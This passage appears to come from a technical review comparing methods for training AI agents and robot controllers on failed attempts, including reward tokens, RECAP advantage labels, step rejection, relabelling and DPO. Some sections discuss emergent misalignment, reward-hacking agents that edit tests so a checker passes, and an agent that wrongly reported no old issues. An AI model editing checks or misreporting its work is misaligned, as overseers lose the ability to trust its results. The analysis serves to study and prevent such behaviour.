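Training on the model's own outputs may weaken the trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions with obvious lies under a prompt that asked for them. Given that prompt again, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 12% of the time if it had written the training lies itself and about 22% if Qwen3-32B had written them. Prompts similar or opposite to the training prompt brought back no misalignment in the model trained on its own lies. But the advantage didn't hold for every model, so Zhong and colleagues' use of Qwen's own failures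 doesn't guarantee a weaker trigger.

Another approach is to train the model further so that the label no longer triggers the bad behaviour. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) does this by restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it would have without the prompt. For a reward-conditioned agent, this would stop the low-reward token from triggering bad behaviour, but it would also make the token useless for guidance or for producing varied attempts during GRPO.

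### Honest mistakes and useful steps

Most failed tool calls are very different from malicious advice. An agent that uses `cp` instead of `mv` has misunderstood the task or the tool, and there is little reason to expect training on such mistakes to make it hostile. However, Tan and colleagues found some emergent misalignment after training on harmless-looking data about unpopular tastes in art, music and literature.

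The labels also differ in how specific they are. "You always speak in Spanish" names the behaviour that should not carry over when the label is removed, so the model can still learn the capitals. The low_reward token only scores the run as a whole, so if the model learned to limit the mistakes to runs with that token, it would also limit the useful steps that made the run worth keeping.

Even descriptive prompts sometimes suppress traits they were not meant to. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated a model against playfulness, it also failed to learn the empathy they wanted, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. In Tan and colleagues' GPT-4.1 experiment, the model learned to write in capitals less strongly when it was inoculated against Spanish. A reward token describes much less than these prompts, so it may be less effective at separating a useful step from the mistake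 next to it.

Filtered fine-tuning isn't a safe default either. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained web agents on demonstrations of harmless tasks. The share of harmful tasks that Llama-3.1-8B completed rose from 23.81% to 61.90%, while its refusals fell from 31.75% to 7.94%. Lost refusals can explain at most 24 points of the 38-point rise, so greater skill must explain the rest. Qwen2.5-7B completed far more harmful tasks after training even though it refused slightly more of them. A developer testing whether labelled failures make an agent less safe should therefore compare an agent trained with them to one trained on successes alone, not to the original model.

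### Cheating that earned a high reward

Inoculation prompting trains the bad behaviour under a prompt that nobody uses in deployment. But when cheating fools the checker, reward-conditioned fine-tuning trains it under the high-reward token, which appears in every deployed prompt.

Suppose 5% of an agent's training runs cheat, for instance by editing a test instead of fixing the program, and the checker passes all of them. The other 95% are honest attempts, of which a fifth pass. Cheating then makes up

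0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 21%

of the successful runs. An agent that perfectly learned the high-reward behaviour would cheat four times as often as the agents in the data. Filtered fine-tuning has the same target, so the label isn't the source of the problem. Guidance would make it much worse, since w = 3 raises the share of cheating to 87%.

This argument rests on the arithmetic of conditioning, not on an experiment with reward tokens. The closest evidence comes from Dymkiewicz and colleagues, who deliberately labelled some bad examples as clean. The more they mislabelled, the more often the unwanted trait appeared under ordinary prompts. Labelling clean examples as bad did little harm, even though at the same error rate it affected three times as many training examples. They conclude that only examples confidently identified as clean should be trained without the inoculation prompt.

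The equivalent for a reward-conditioned agent would be to reserve the high-reward token for successes that a second check has confirmed as honest. Doubtful passes could get a third label, or keep the high-reward token with an added sentence stating that the run only had to satisfy the checker. The developer would leave that sentence out in deployment. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss of performance when they used inoculation prompts on clean data, although one of their models became worse at following instructions. If that holds for agents, treating an honest run as doubtful should do little harm to performance.

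## Advantage labels in robots that learn from their own attempts

The largest practical use of reward conditioning is in robotics, where developers train controllers on human demonstrations, human corrections and the robot's own good and bad attempts. The results apply to tool-using agents only by analogy, because a robot outputs movements rather than text. But the robot experiments include comparisons that the agent studies lack, such as training with advantage labels versus filtering the same data.

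The best-known method is RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it in *π∗0.6* to train a controller of the same name. The controller is a vision-language-action model, a vision-language model with an added part that produces short sequences of movements from camera images and an instruction.

### How RECAP labels each action

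People judge whether each of the robot's attempts at a task succeeded, and in some attempts a person takes control to correct a mistake. Each step before the last gets a reward of −1. The last step gets 0 if the attempt succeeded and a large penalty if it failed. In a successful attempt, the total reward still to come is therefore minus the number of steps remaining.

A separate value model learns to predict this total from the images and the instruction. The advantage compares its predictions before and after an action:

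advantage = reward over the next 50 steps + value after them − value before them

Suppose the value model predicts that folding a shirt will take another 1,000 steps. If it predicts 900 more after the next 50 steps (about a second), the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = +50, because the robot is 50 steps ahead of the first prediction. If it still predicts 1,000, the advantage is −50, because the robot has wasted those 50 steps.

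A threshold turns this number into the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", which the policy reads just before producing its actions. Human corrections always get the positive label. The policy then trains on all the data by supervised learning, with the label removed from a random 30% of examples. At run time the policy gets the positive label, usually without guidance. When Amin and colleagues did use guidance, they kept its power moderate (around 1.5 to 2.5) because high values could make the robot's movements too aggressive.

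The advantage label can change within an attempt, unlike a run-level reward token. A robot that folds a sleeve neatly and later drops the shirt can get a positive label for the fold and a negative one for the drop. A clumsy movement in a successful attempt can also get a negative label.

### Laundry, coffee and boxes

The baseline was the same pretrained model after fine-tuning on demonstrations of the task, all with the positive label. Amin and colleagues then collected new attempts and retrained it:

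| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, without corrections | Success above 90% after one round; 50% more completed per hour after two |
| Fold varied laundry (tested on button-up shirts) | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | More than twice as many completed per hour; about half as many failures |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | More than twice as many completed per hour; about half as many failures |
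| Assemble boxes | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Fewer completed per hour after one round, twice as many after two |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up | 200 s | 600 in each of two rounds | 97% success |

These gains combine the effects of new data, labels and, in several tasks, human corrections. To test the labels more directly, Amin and colleagues used the same T-shirt and shorts data to train one policy with PPO and another with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly than bad ones. Both completed far fewer items per hour than the RECAP policy. But they started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the labels in the new data weren't the only difference. Amin and colleagues didn't train a model on the new attempts without labels, or on a filtered set of those attempts.

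### Labels compared with filtering

Two later experiments did include filtering. In simulation, O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, collected 50 attempts per task from one policy and used them to train it further. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, trained a real robot to open a wardrobe door using 200 human demonstrations, half of which included deliberate mistakes and recoveries. Both also developed their own ways of choosing labels:

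| Training | *DistAL*, average success | *ALIGN*, wardrobe door |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering or labels | 75.1% (before the new attempts) | 34% (all demonstrations) |
| Filtered imitation | 74.8% | 76% |
| RECAP-style labels | 77.2% | 64% |
| The study's own labels | 78.4% | 86% |

In DistAL, RECAP-style labels beat filtering by 2.4 points on average, but the results varied widely between tests. Success rose from 41% to 62% when the camera had moved, and from 60% to 76% with noisy images. It fell from 78% to 64% when the objects were arranged differently, and from 74% to 65% when the instruction was reworded. O'Mahoney and Havoutis think the labels helped the policy recover from visual changes but made it worse when a familiar-looking scene required different behaviour. This would be a serious weakness in a tool-using agent, which often has to do different things with the same files. The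 filtered policy was not trained on failed attempts, so training on failures, rather than the labels, could explain some of the difference.

The wardrobe experiment is a cleaner test because the filter and ALIGN's labels came from the same classifier. Filtering removed only 5.7% of the video frames but raised success from 34% to 76%. Keeping those frames and labeling them negative gave 86%. With 50 trials per method, the margin of error on this 10-point difference is about 15 points, so the labels may not have helped. RECAP-style labels did 12 points worse than filtering, which is also within the margin of error.

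Wang, Qiu and colleagues also tested labels on two other tasks, using the same demonstrations in each comparison. In bowl stacking, the robot succeeded in 50% of trials without labels, 50% with RECAP-style labels and 70% with ALIGN's labels. In key hanging, the corresponding rates were 3%, 27% and 40%. Each result comes from only 30 trials, but the key task is reasonable evidence that labels can help on the same data. However, all the demonstrations eventually succeeded, so the negative labels marked temporary mistakes rather than failed attempts.

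These labels were in the prompt. Feeding ALIGN's labels into every layer of the part that produces movements raised success to 90% on bowls and 57% on keys. Kumar and colleagues' network had a similar safeguard against ignoring the reward. A language model agent writes its tool calls with the same network that reads the prompt, so it may need such a safeguard less.

*ROVE* (2026) compares labels with filtering on a humanoid robot, using the same value model for both. Labels gave a higher average success rate across two tasks. After three rounds, success had risen from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster. But the labelled policy also used guidance, which a policy trained only on filtered data can't use. Each result also came from just 20 or 30 trials.

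The same experiments give a reason not to label every human correction as positive. People controlling the humanoid often hesitated when they took over, and a policy that imitated all their corrections did worse than one trained only on the original demonstrations.

Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ExToken*, used a RECAP-style method as a baseline. It raised the success rate at folding clothes from 75% to 90% after two rounds of 20 attempts, but that is only three more successes in 20 trials. They didn't compare the method with filtering.

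### A chess robot that did not improve

The largest test showed no benefit from labels or filtering. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to move a chess king between two named squares. They combined 1,000 demonstrations with 1,000 of the robot's own attempts, then repeated the experiment with 10,000 of each. They tried filtering, RECAP-style labels and a single outcome label for each attempt. With 1,000 test trials per model, none of these beat imitating the demonstrations alone by more than the evaluation noise. Filtering was about three points ahead at two intermediate stages of training, but not at the end.

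They also changed the label on a trained policy:

| Label at run time | Success |
|---|---|
| Positive | 30% |
| None | 26% |
| Negative | 24% |
| Positive, with guidance at 1.5 | 31% |
| Positive, with guidance at 2.5 | 23% |

The 6-point gap between the positive and negative labels is larger than the margin of error of about 4 points, so the policy responded to the label. But the positive label only brought it back to about the level of a policy trained on demonstrations alone, and strong guidance removed that gain.

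When Kripner and Straka trained a large value model for several passes over the same attempts, it memorised how each had ended. If a value model's predictions already match the outcomes, every advantage is close to zero and the labels become arbitrary. They switched to a smaller model and trained it for only one pass over the data. Their version of RECAP also left out label-conditioned pretraining and human corrections, either of which might have changed the results. Each configuration had only one training run.

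### Choosing the threshold and the length of a labelled segment

Advantage labels let the developer choose what share of examples is positive, whereas the success rate determines that share with run-level tokens. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of demonstration data was positive in pretraining and about 40% of new attempts were positive in fine-tuning. For T-shirts and shorts, they used 10% because the robot was already reliable but slow.

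The share of actions labeled positive limits how much the label can change the policy. By Bayes' rule, if a share s of the actions in some situation is labeled positive, the positive label can make an action at most 1/s times as common as it was in the data. The limit is about 3.3 times for a 30% share and 10 times for a 10% share. A lower share allows larger changes but leaves fewer positive examples to learn from.

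O'Mahoney and Havoutis and the ROVE experiments both marked the top 30% of the data as positive, while Wang, Qiu and colleagues marked the top 70% in their version of RECAP. The difference may come from an inconsistency in the description of RECAP. It sets the pretraining threshold at the 30th percentile in one place, which would make about 70% of the data positive, but says in another that about 30% is positive. Amin and colleagues don't report how changing the threshold affects performance, so 30% is more a convention than a tested optimum.

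It also isn't clear that labels for short segments are better than labels for whole runs. In the chess experiment, both did about as well as imitation alone. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, compared the two kinds of label using 5,000 human demonstrations of uneven quality. They rated the demonstrations by measuring progress in the simulator, pretrained three robot models with the ratings as labels, and then fine-tuned them on new tasks. Labels for whole demonstrations did better than labels for short segments in five of six comparisons.

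With one measure of progress, whole-demonstration labels raised average success over plain imitation by 0.6, 3.8 and 2.1 points on the three models. On one of the models, filtering beat labels in all four comparisons. Segment labels may have done poorly because Yan and colleagues ranked segments across the whole dataset. Necessary, careful movements that make little visible progress would get low labels, and at run time the robot would always get the top label.

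### Applying this to tool calls

For a pass-or-fail tool task, the value model would read the history and predict the chance of success. In the earlier example, the agent correctly moves report.csv but stops without deleting temp.log. Suppose the predicted chance is 60% at the start and 70% after the move. The correct move then has an advantage of +10 points, while the mistaken stop has an advantage of −70.

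Training a value model on a few thousand runs risks the memorisation that Kripner and Straka found, because a long conversation contains many details that identify the run. *CLIFT* (2026) describes an alternative robot method without a value model. It labels a short sequence of actions as positive if its return is in the top 30% among sequences that started from similar states. Applying this method to text would require deciding which conversations are similar.

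In some tool environments, the developer can estimate a call's advantage more directly by copying a simulated file system before and after the call, running the agent many times from each copy, and comparing the success rates. If about half of the runs succeed, estimating the difference to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 200 runs from each copy, so this is practical for only a few calls.

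Random tool results are a harder problem. In the earlier search example, call A finds the document 80% of the time, call B finds it 20% of the time, and 38% of all runs succeed. RECAP's formula scores an action by the situation that follows it, so call A would get an advantage of +62 points when the search worked and −38 when it didn't. With a threshold of zero, the calls labeled positive would be the same ones that get the run-level success token, and the agent would still choose A only 63% of the time.

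A model that scored each call before seeing its result would give A an advantage of +42 points and B an advantage of −18 points. Under the positive label, the agent would then always choose A and succeed 80% of the time. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that scoring actions directly is better in principle, but found their simpler estimate highly reliable. That estimate may be less reliable for web searches than for folding shirts.

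RECAP's step penalty could also be useful for agents, since checkers such as BFCL's do not penalize unnecessary calls. A small penalty per call would tend to give a pointless search a negative label, but it could also give one to a call that checks the agent's work.

Failed attempts are usually easier to replace for agents than for robots. A robot attempt takes minutes, and a person often has to reset the scene afterwards, so there is a strong reason to use every attempt. In a simulated tool environment, the developer can often discard failures and run the agent again. Failures are harder to replace when the agent sends real emails or spends real money, so there is more reason to use them.

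Labelling each call also changes how the developer must build prompts. These robot policies act mainly on current camera images, while an agent rereads its whole history. If old labels stayed in that history, the agent would see a mixture of positive and negative labels in training but only positive ones in deployment. Removing the old labels before each turn would avoid the mismatch, but the developer would then have to treat each turn as a separate training example.

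## Other ways to use failed runs, compared

Developers have at least six other ways to use failed runs. They can keep only the good steps, relabel a run as a success at a different task, train the model away from bad calls, weight each run by its outcome, use online reinforcement learning, or show the agent a failure without training on it. Few studies of these methods include a reward token as a baseline. In the clearest study that does, the token made almost no difference, and discarding the failed runs worked about as well or better.

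### Keeping only the good steps

GPT-4 fails about 65% of the training tasks in WebShop, a simulated shop with over a million products. In *Exploring Expert Failures Improves LLM Agent Tuning*, Lan, Bai and colleagues (2025) found that these failed runs contained useful steps their own agent hadn't learned, such as moving to the next page when everything on the first was too expensive.

Exploring Expert Failures (EEF) finds helpful steps in failed expert runs by experiment. It starts the agent from five evenly spaced points in a failed run and lets it try to finish the task from each. If the agent fails from the beginning but succeeds from a later point, the expert's steps up to that point presumably helped. The agent then trains on those steps followed by its own successful ending. This joins parts of two runs into one that actually succeeds, which conditioning on outcomes generally can't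 do.

EEF also identifies expert mistakes that the agent can learn to recover from. If the agent succeeds from one point in the expert's run but fails from the next, the expert probably made a mistake in between. When a successful run passes through the position after the mistake, EEF trains the agent only on the steps that follow that position.

One attempt from each point is a noisy test of whether the expert's steps helped. If those steps made no difference and the agent had a 50% chance of success from every point, it would still fail from the beginning and succeed from a later point on 48% of tasks. The noise probably does little harm, since the joined run still succeeds.

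Lan and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on expert runs, mostly from GPT-4, and included NAT as a baseline. The table gives the percentage of test tasks completed in WebShop and in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments:

| Training | WebShop, 11,338 expert runs | WebShop, 2,835 expert runs | ScienceWorld, 2,120 expert runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 46.4 | 39.6 | 61.0 |
| Unlabelled mixing | 37.2 | 39.6 | 53.0 |
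| NAT | 37.2 | 40.4 | 54.0 |
| DPO on pairs of runs | 42.0 | 37.8 | 57.5 |
| Repeated filtered fine-tuning, six attempts per task | 53.6 | 41.4 | 62.5 |
| EEF, six attempts per task | 58.4 | 46.8 | 68.5 |

Adding NAT's label to unlabelled mixing raised scores by between 0 and 1 point. On the larger WebShop set, both methods scored 9 points below training on successes alone. The scores are consistent with a test set of 500 tasks, which would give a margin of error of about 6 points, so this loss is unlikely to be chance. Both agents also scored about the same as GPT-4 (35.6%), as expected if they were imitating all of its runs regardless of outcome.

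This result calls for caution because Lan and colleagues describe a label for the failures but not for the successes. If the successes had no label, the agent never learned to follow an explicit request for success, and NAT's original pair of labels might have done better.

EEF beat repeated filtering by 5 to 6 points on all three tests, with the same number of attempts per task. Each lead is within its margin of error, but the consistency is encouraging. Adding failed and successful runs from GPT-3.5, which cost a thirtieth as much as GPT-4's, raised the WebShop scores further, to 62.0% and 50.0%. Unlike reward tokens, EEF requires an environment the developer can restore to the middle of a run.

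*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (JetBrains Research, 2026) instead uses a language model as a critic, which reads each failed run once and marks every step as good, unnecessary, a mistake or a recovery. The mistakes stay in the context, but training computes no loss on them, so the agent can learn to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

JetBrains Research checked 20 failed coding runs by hand and found that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. A run-level token would put the other 76% under the low-reward label too. The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on another model's runs and tested it on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each result is the average of seven repetitions:

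| Training runs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failures | 27.7% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, unlabelled | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failures, mistakes masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successes | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successes and 5,000 failures, mistakes masked | 32.2% |

Training on failures alone gave the model most of the improvement that training on successes did. When the model trained on a mixture of successes and failures, masking the mistakes raised its score by 3.7 points with the same runs. The masked mixture beat successes alone by only 1.3 points, or between six and seven tasks, and used twice as many runs. The method also depends on how strict the critic is, which the developer has to tune for each dataset.

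### Giving a failed run a new goal

Schmidhuber's original form of reward conditioning relabels each trial with the reward it received. Ding's AgentHER instead relabels a run with a goal it reached. One language model lists what the agent achieved and writes a request that the run would have satisfied, then a second model checks that the run fits the request. The agent trains on the run as a success at the new request. It also trains with DPO to prefer the run under the new request to the same run under the old one.

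Ding collected 3,000 failures and 500 successes from GPT-3.5 on WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, and tested on 200 other tasks. Qwen2.5-7B completed 17.8% of these after training on successes alone and 26.5% with AgentHER. With AgentHER minus its DPO step, a fairer comparison with reward-conditioned fine-tuning, it completed 24.0%. On ToolBench, the full method raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 72.6%.

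One of Ding's baselines is close to using a reward token. It put the sentence "the following attempt failed" before each failure and scored 14.5%, compared with 13.9% for the same failures without the sentence. Ding doesn't describe a matching sentence for successes, or say clearly whether these two baselines trained on the successes at all. The comparison therefore shows that a failure notice alone does little, but it doesn't fully test reward-conditioned fine-tuning.

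The size of AgentHER's advantage is also uncertain. When Ding gave the failed runs random requests instead of matching ones, the agent still completed 20.4% of tasks, so 2.6 points of the 8.7-point gain didn't depend on matching the requests to the runs. Some of the figures also look wrong. Ding lists the untrained model's result as 8.2% with no variation between runs, but one set of answers to 200 tasks can only give a multiple of 0.5%, unless the score is a weighted average.

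Ding's own example shows how relabelling can go wrong. The user asked for a software project's open issues that had not been updated for 30 days. The agent found 11 open issues, kept the eight with recent updates, and reported that there were no old ones. The other three were presumably what the user wanted. The relabelled request asks for all the open issues with their labels and dates, and both models accepted it with high confidence, even though the agent's final summary covered only the eight recent ones.

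AgentHER needs no further runs in the environment, but it does need failures that achieved something. Relabelling helped most with incomplete runs and runs that broke one of the user's conditions, and it added only about 2 points for runs that ended in a tool error. Relabelling can't solve the original task, so the hardest requests may still have no successful example.

### Pushing probability away from bad calls

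Reward-conditioned fine-tuning never lowers the probability of a bad call directly. Unlikelihood training does, with the loss

loss = −Σ log(1 − π(token))

summed over the tokens of the bad call. The loss is large when the model considers a bad token likely and close to zero when it doesn't. DPO compares a good continuation with a bad one:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(good) / π_ref(good)) − log(π(bad) / π_ref(bad))])

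Here π_ref is a frozen copy of the model, β sets how strongly training responds to the difference, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the good continuation more strongly than the frozen copy does.

In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (October 2026), Kovalenko and Redchych ran a controlled test of both on Qwen3-4B. They first fine-tuned the model on successful tool-calling runs in a simulated office. They then built 7,580 pairs, each containing a good and a bad next turn for the same conversation. The bad turns included wrong arguments, unnecessary calls and deletions without the user's permission.

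Every version trained for another 300 steps from the same starting point. The control trained only on positive examples. The others saw the same amount of positive data plus a penalty on the bad turns, using unlikelihood, DPO or negative preference optimization (NPO), which limits the penalty by comparing the model with a frozen copy:

| Training | Office, new kinds of task | Online shop, unseen tools | Correctly declines when no tool fits (BFCL) | Multi-turn BFCL |
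|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 81.3% | 83.7% | 77.5% | 24.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 77.8% | 62.9% | 66.2% | 27.8% |
| NPO | 77.4% | 71.3% | 58.3% | 24.8% |
| DPO | 78.7% | 67.1% | 69.2% | 24.2% |

All three did worse than the control on both main tests, and using the bad turns didn't fix the mistakes it was meant to. For example, when two contacts had the same name, no version learned to ask which one the user meant.

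The penalties seem to have also affected calls that only resembled the bad ones. One type of penalized turn handled items one at a time when a single batch call would have worked. With unlikelihood training, success at adding several items to a cart in the shop fell from 96% to 30%.

Unlikelihood raised multi-turn BFCL accuracy by 3.8 points, and DPO reduced purchases, cancellations and refunds made without confirmation from 24 to 5. A version of unlikelihood that penalised only unnecessary refusals beat the control in the shop by 4 points, but it declined only 36% of the requests that no tool could serve. Unlikelihood's results held up in a second training run. NPO's second run matched its control on the office tasks but did even worse in the shop.

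Penalties are also easy to get wrong. In an earlier round, Kovalenko and Redchych accidentally penalised the tokens that close a tool call, which good calls need too. The training loss looked normal, but the NPO and DPO models left 29% to 68% of their calls unclosed. Reward-conditioned fine-tuning avoids this problem because every example, good or bad, trains the model to close its calls.

The bad turns came from rules and from an optimiser that found wasted calls, not from real failed runs. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. DPO on whole agent runs has had mixed results. It did worse than training on successes alone in all three of Lan and colleagues' tests, but in Ding's WebArena test it raised the score from 17.8% to 21.0%.

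### Weighting every run by its outcome

*Token-level Advantage Policy Optimization from Negative Feedback in Multi-Turn Agents* (Zhou, Li and Zeng, 2026) uses failed runs without pairing them with successful ones. Its method, TAPO, first fine-tunes a model on expert runs and has it attempt each task several times. TAPO calculates each run's advantage as GRPO does, then makes the tokens of successful runs more likely and those of failed runs less likely, within limits. If every attempt at a task fails, TAPO discards them all.

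TAPO ignores tokens with entropy below 0.01, which are those the model was already almost certain about, such as the end of a half-written word. About half of all tokens fall below this threshold. TAPO also applies a smaller loss to the successful runs, which keeps the model's language from degrading.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on WebShop, ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. These are average scores out of 100, including partial credit:

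| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Expert runs only | 74.2 |
| DPO | 80.2 |
| Filtered fine-tuning on the model's own successes | 84.4 |
| Fixed weights of +1 for successes and −1 for failures | 85.6 |
| TAPO | 89.4 |

Most of TAPO's advantage over filtering came from ALFWorld. On WebShop, TAPO scored slightly lower than filtering (81.9 against 82.1). In an ablation on three of the five test sets, filtering averaged 81.7, weighting all tokens by outcome averaged 83.6, and the full method averaged 87.0, so choosing the right tokens helped more than adding failed runs.

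Performance also seems sensitive to the entropy threshold. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.04 lowered the average on two test sets from 89.6 to 84.0, which is worse than having no threshold. Zhou and colleagues also report ALFWorld results after five passes through the data, but results for the other two after three. Stopping after three passes everywhere would have given 86.0 instead of 87.0.

TAPO assigns credit as coarsely as a reward token does, and a wrong assignment can do more harm. In the earlier example, the model learns the correct move of report.csv under low_reward when trained with reward tokens. TAPO instead makes that move less likely in general, unless successful runs with the same move offset the penalty.

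### Reinforcement learning from a bad start

In online reinforcement learning, the agent produces new failures as it trains, so the failures are always recent and its own. However, this requires a working environment and a checker throughout training. Zhong and colleagues' best agent combined GRPO with reward tokens, so online reinforcement learning and reward conditioning can be used together.

A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a task when all its attempts succeed. In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deal with this by starting attempts from a mistake. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer 7,500 maths problems 128 times each and selected the 2,147 it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each of these, they took one wrong answer, cut it off where the model had about an even chance of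 still reaching the right answer, and ran reinforcement learning from there.

If a model solves a problem 125 times out of 128, only 32% of groups of 16 attempts will contain both successes and failures. Nearly every group will contain both if the attempts start from a prefix with an even chance of success.

Using the failed runs raised average accuracy on five maths tests from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning reached 40.7% when trained on the same problems and 40.9% when trained on all 7,500. Training on the same number of new, moderately difficult problems reached 44.0%, so using the failures helped about as much as using new problems.

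The low-reward token in RC-GRPO has the same purpose, but failed prefixes seem better suited to it because all 16 attempts start from the same prefix. Differences in reward then depend on what the model does next, not on which token it was given.

The trained model recovered better from mistakes but gained less from a correct start. When it continued from the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. When it continued from the first 30% of a correct one, its accuracy rose by 12.1 points, compared with 20.0 for the original.

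Finding the rare failures took 960,000 attempts. Kim and colleagues avoided some of the later work by cutting every wrong answer in half, which gave 44.3%. They tested only one model, without tools. For an agent, the developer would also have to restore the files and databases to their state at the end of the prefix.

### Showing failures without training on them

Most agents already learn from failure in one sense, because the software adds each failed call and its error message to the conversation. Gumaan found in *Feedback That Backfires* (August 2026) that this can make small models more likely to repeat the failed call. Gumaan tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters in a simulated office with 12 tools, and also tested three of them on repairing Python programs.

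Gumaan measured the probability of a bad call before the attempt and again after the model had seen it fail. Among four candidate calls in the office, that probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54 on average, and it rose in all six models.

When the models always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The three models in the SmolLM2 family did so in 27% to 43% of cases, and the other three in 0% to 3%.

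To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement. The call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mostly copying it, regardless of the message. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect.

Deleting the failure and starting again made exact repetition 2.6 times as common as leaving the failure in, because a model that always picks its most likely call makes the same call again in the same situation. This should be less of a problem for an agent that samples its calls with some randomness.

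Within each model family, the larger model was less prone to repeat. Gumaan rejects any extrapolation to much larger models, so it is unclear how much the problem affects the agents companies deploy today.

Describing failures in words seems to work better. Ding's WebArena test included Reflexion, which has the model critique its failed attempts, and ExpeL, which extracts general rules from past runs. Without any training, Reflexion raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 8.2% to 15.6%, and ExpeL raised it to 18.4%. ExpeL matched fine-tuning on successes (17.8%), although the doubts about Ding's figures apply here too. With both methods, the agent has to read the lessons again in every new conversation.

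### Direct and indirect comparisons

Only four of the studies covered here ran head-to-head tests. Lan and colleagues compared a failure label with filtering, unlabelled mixing, DPO and EEF on the same tasks. Ding compared a failure notice with relabelling and DPO, with the limits described above. Wang and colleagues compared NAT with DPO and PPO, and Zhong and colleagues compared GRPO with and without reward tokens. The studies of step rejection, unlikelihood, TAPO, failed prefixes and failures in the context include no reward token, so the table below only places their results side by side, and those results come from different models and benchmarks.

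| Method | Data needed | Extra compute | Pairs required | Credit | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward tokens | Successes and failures | Longer training | No | Whole run | Labels added 1 to 2.5 points in NAT's main maths tests, and 0 to 1 in Lan and colleagues' agent tests |
| Exploring Expert Failures | Expert runs and an environment that can restart mid-run | Six attempts per task in each round | No | Groups of steps | 5 to 6 points above repeated filtering |
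| Step rejection | Successes, failures and a critic model | One critic call per failed run | No | Steps | 32.2%, against 30.9% for successes alone |
| Relabelling | Failures that achieved something | About four model calls per run | No | Whole run | 24.0% without DPO, against 17.8% for successes alone |
| DPO and unlikelihood | Bad calls or runs, usually with good ones | A frozen copy of the model for DPO | DPO only | Whole run or single turn | 3 to 21 points below the control in Kovalenko and Redchych's main tests |
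| TAPO | Several runs per task, some successful | New attempts at each task | No | Whole run, applied to uncertain tokens | 89.4, against 84.4 for filtering |
| Reinforcement learning from failed prefixes | A checker and rare failures | Up to 128 attempts per problem before training | No | Everything after the prefix | 44.5%, against 40.7% for ordinary reinforcement learning, in maths only |
| Failures in the context | Failures on the current or earlier tasks | Longer prompts | No | None, since nothing is trained | Verbatim failed calls made small models repeat them; descriptions removed 76% of the effect |
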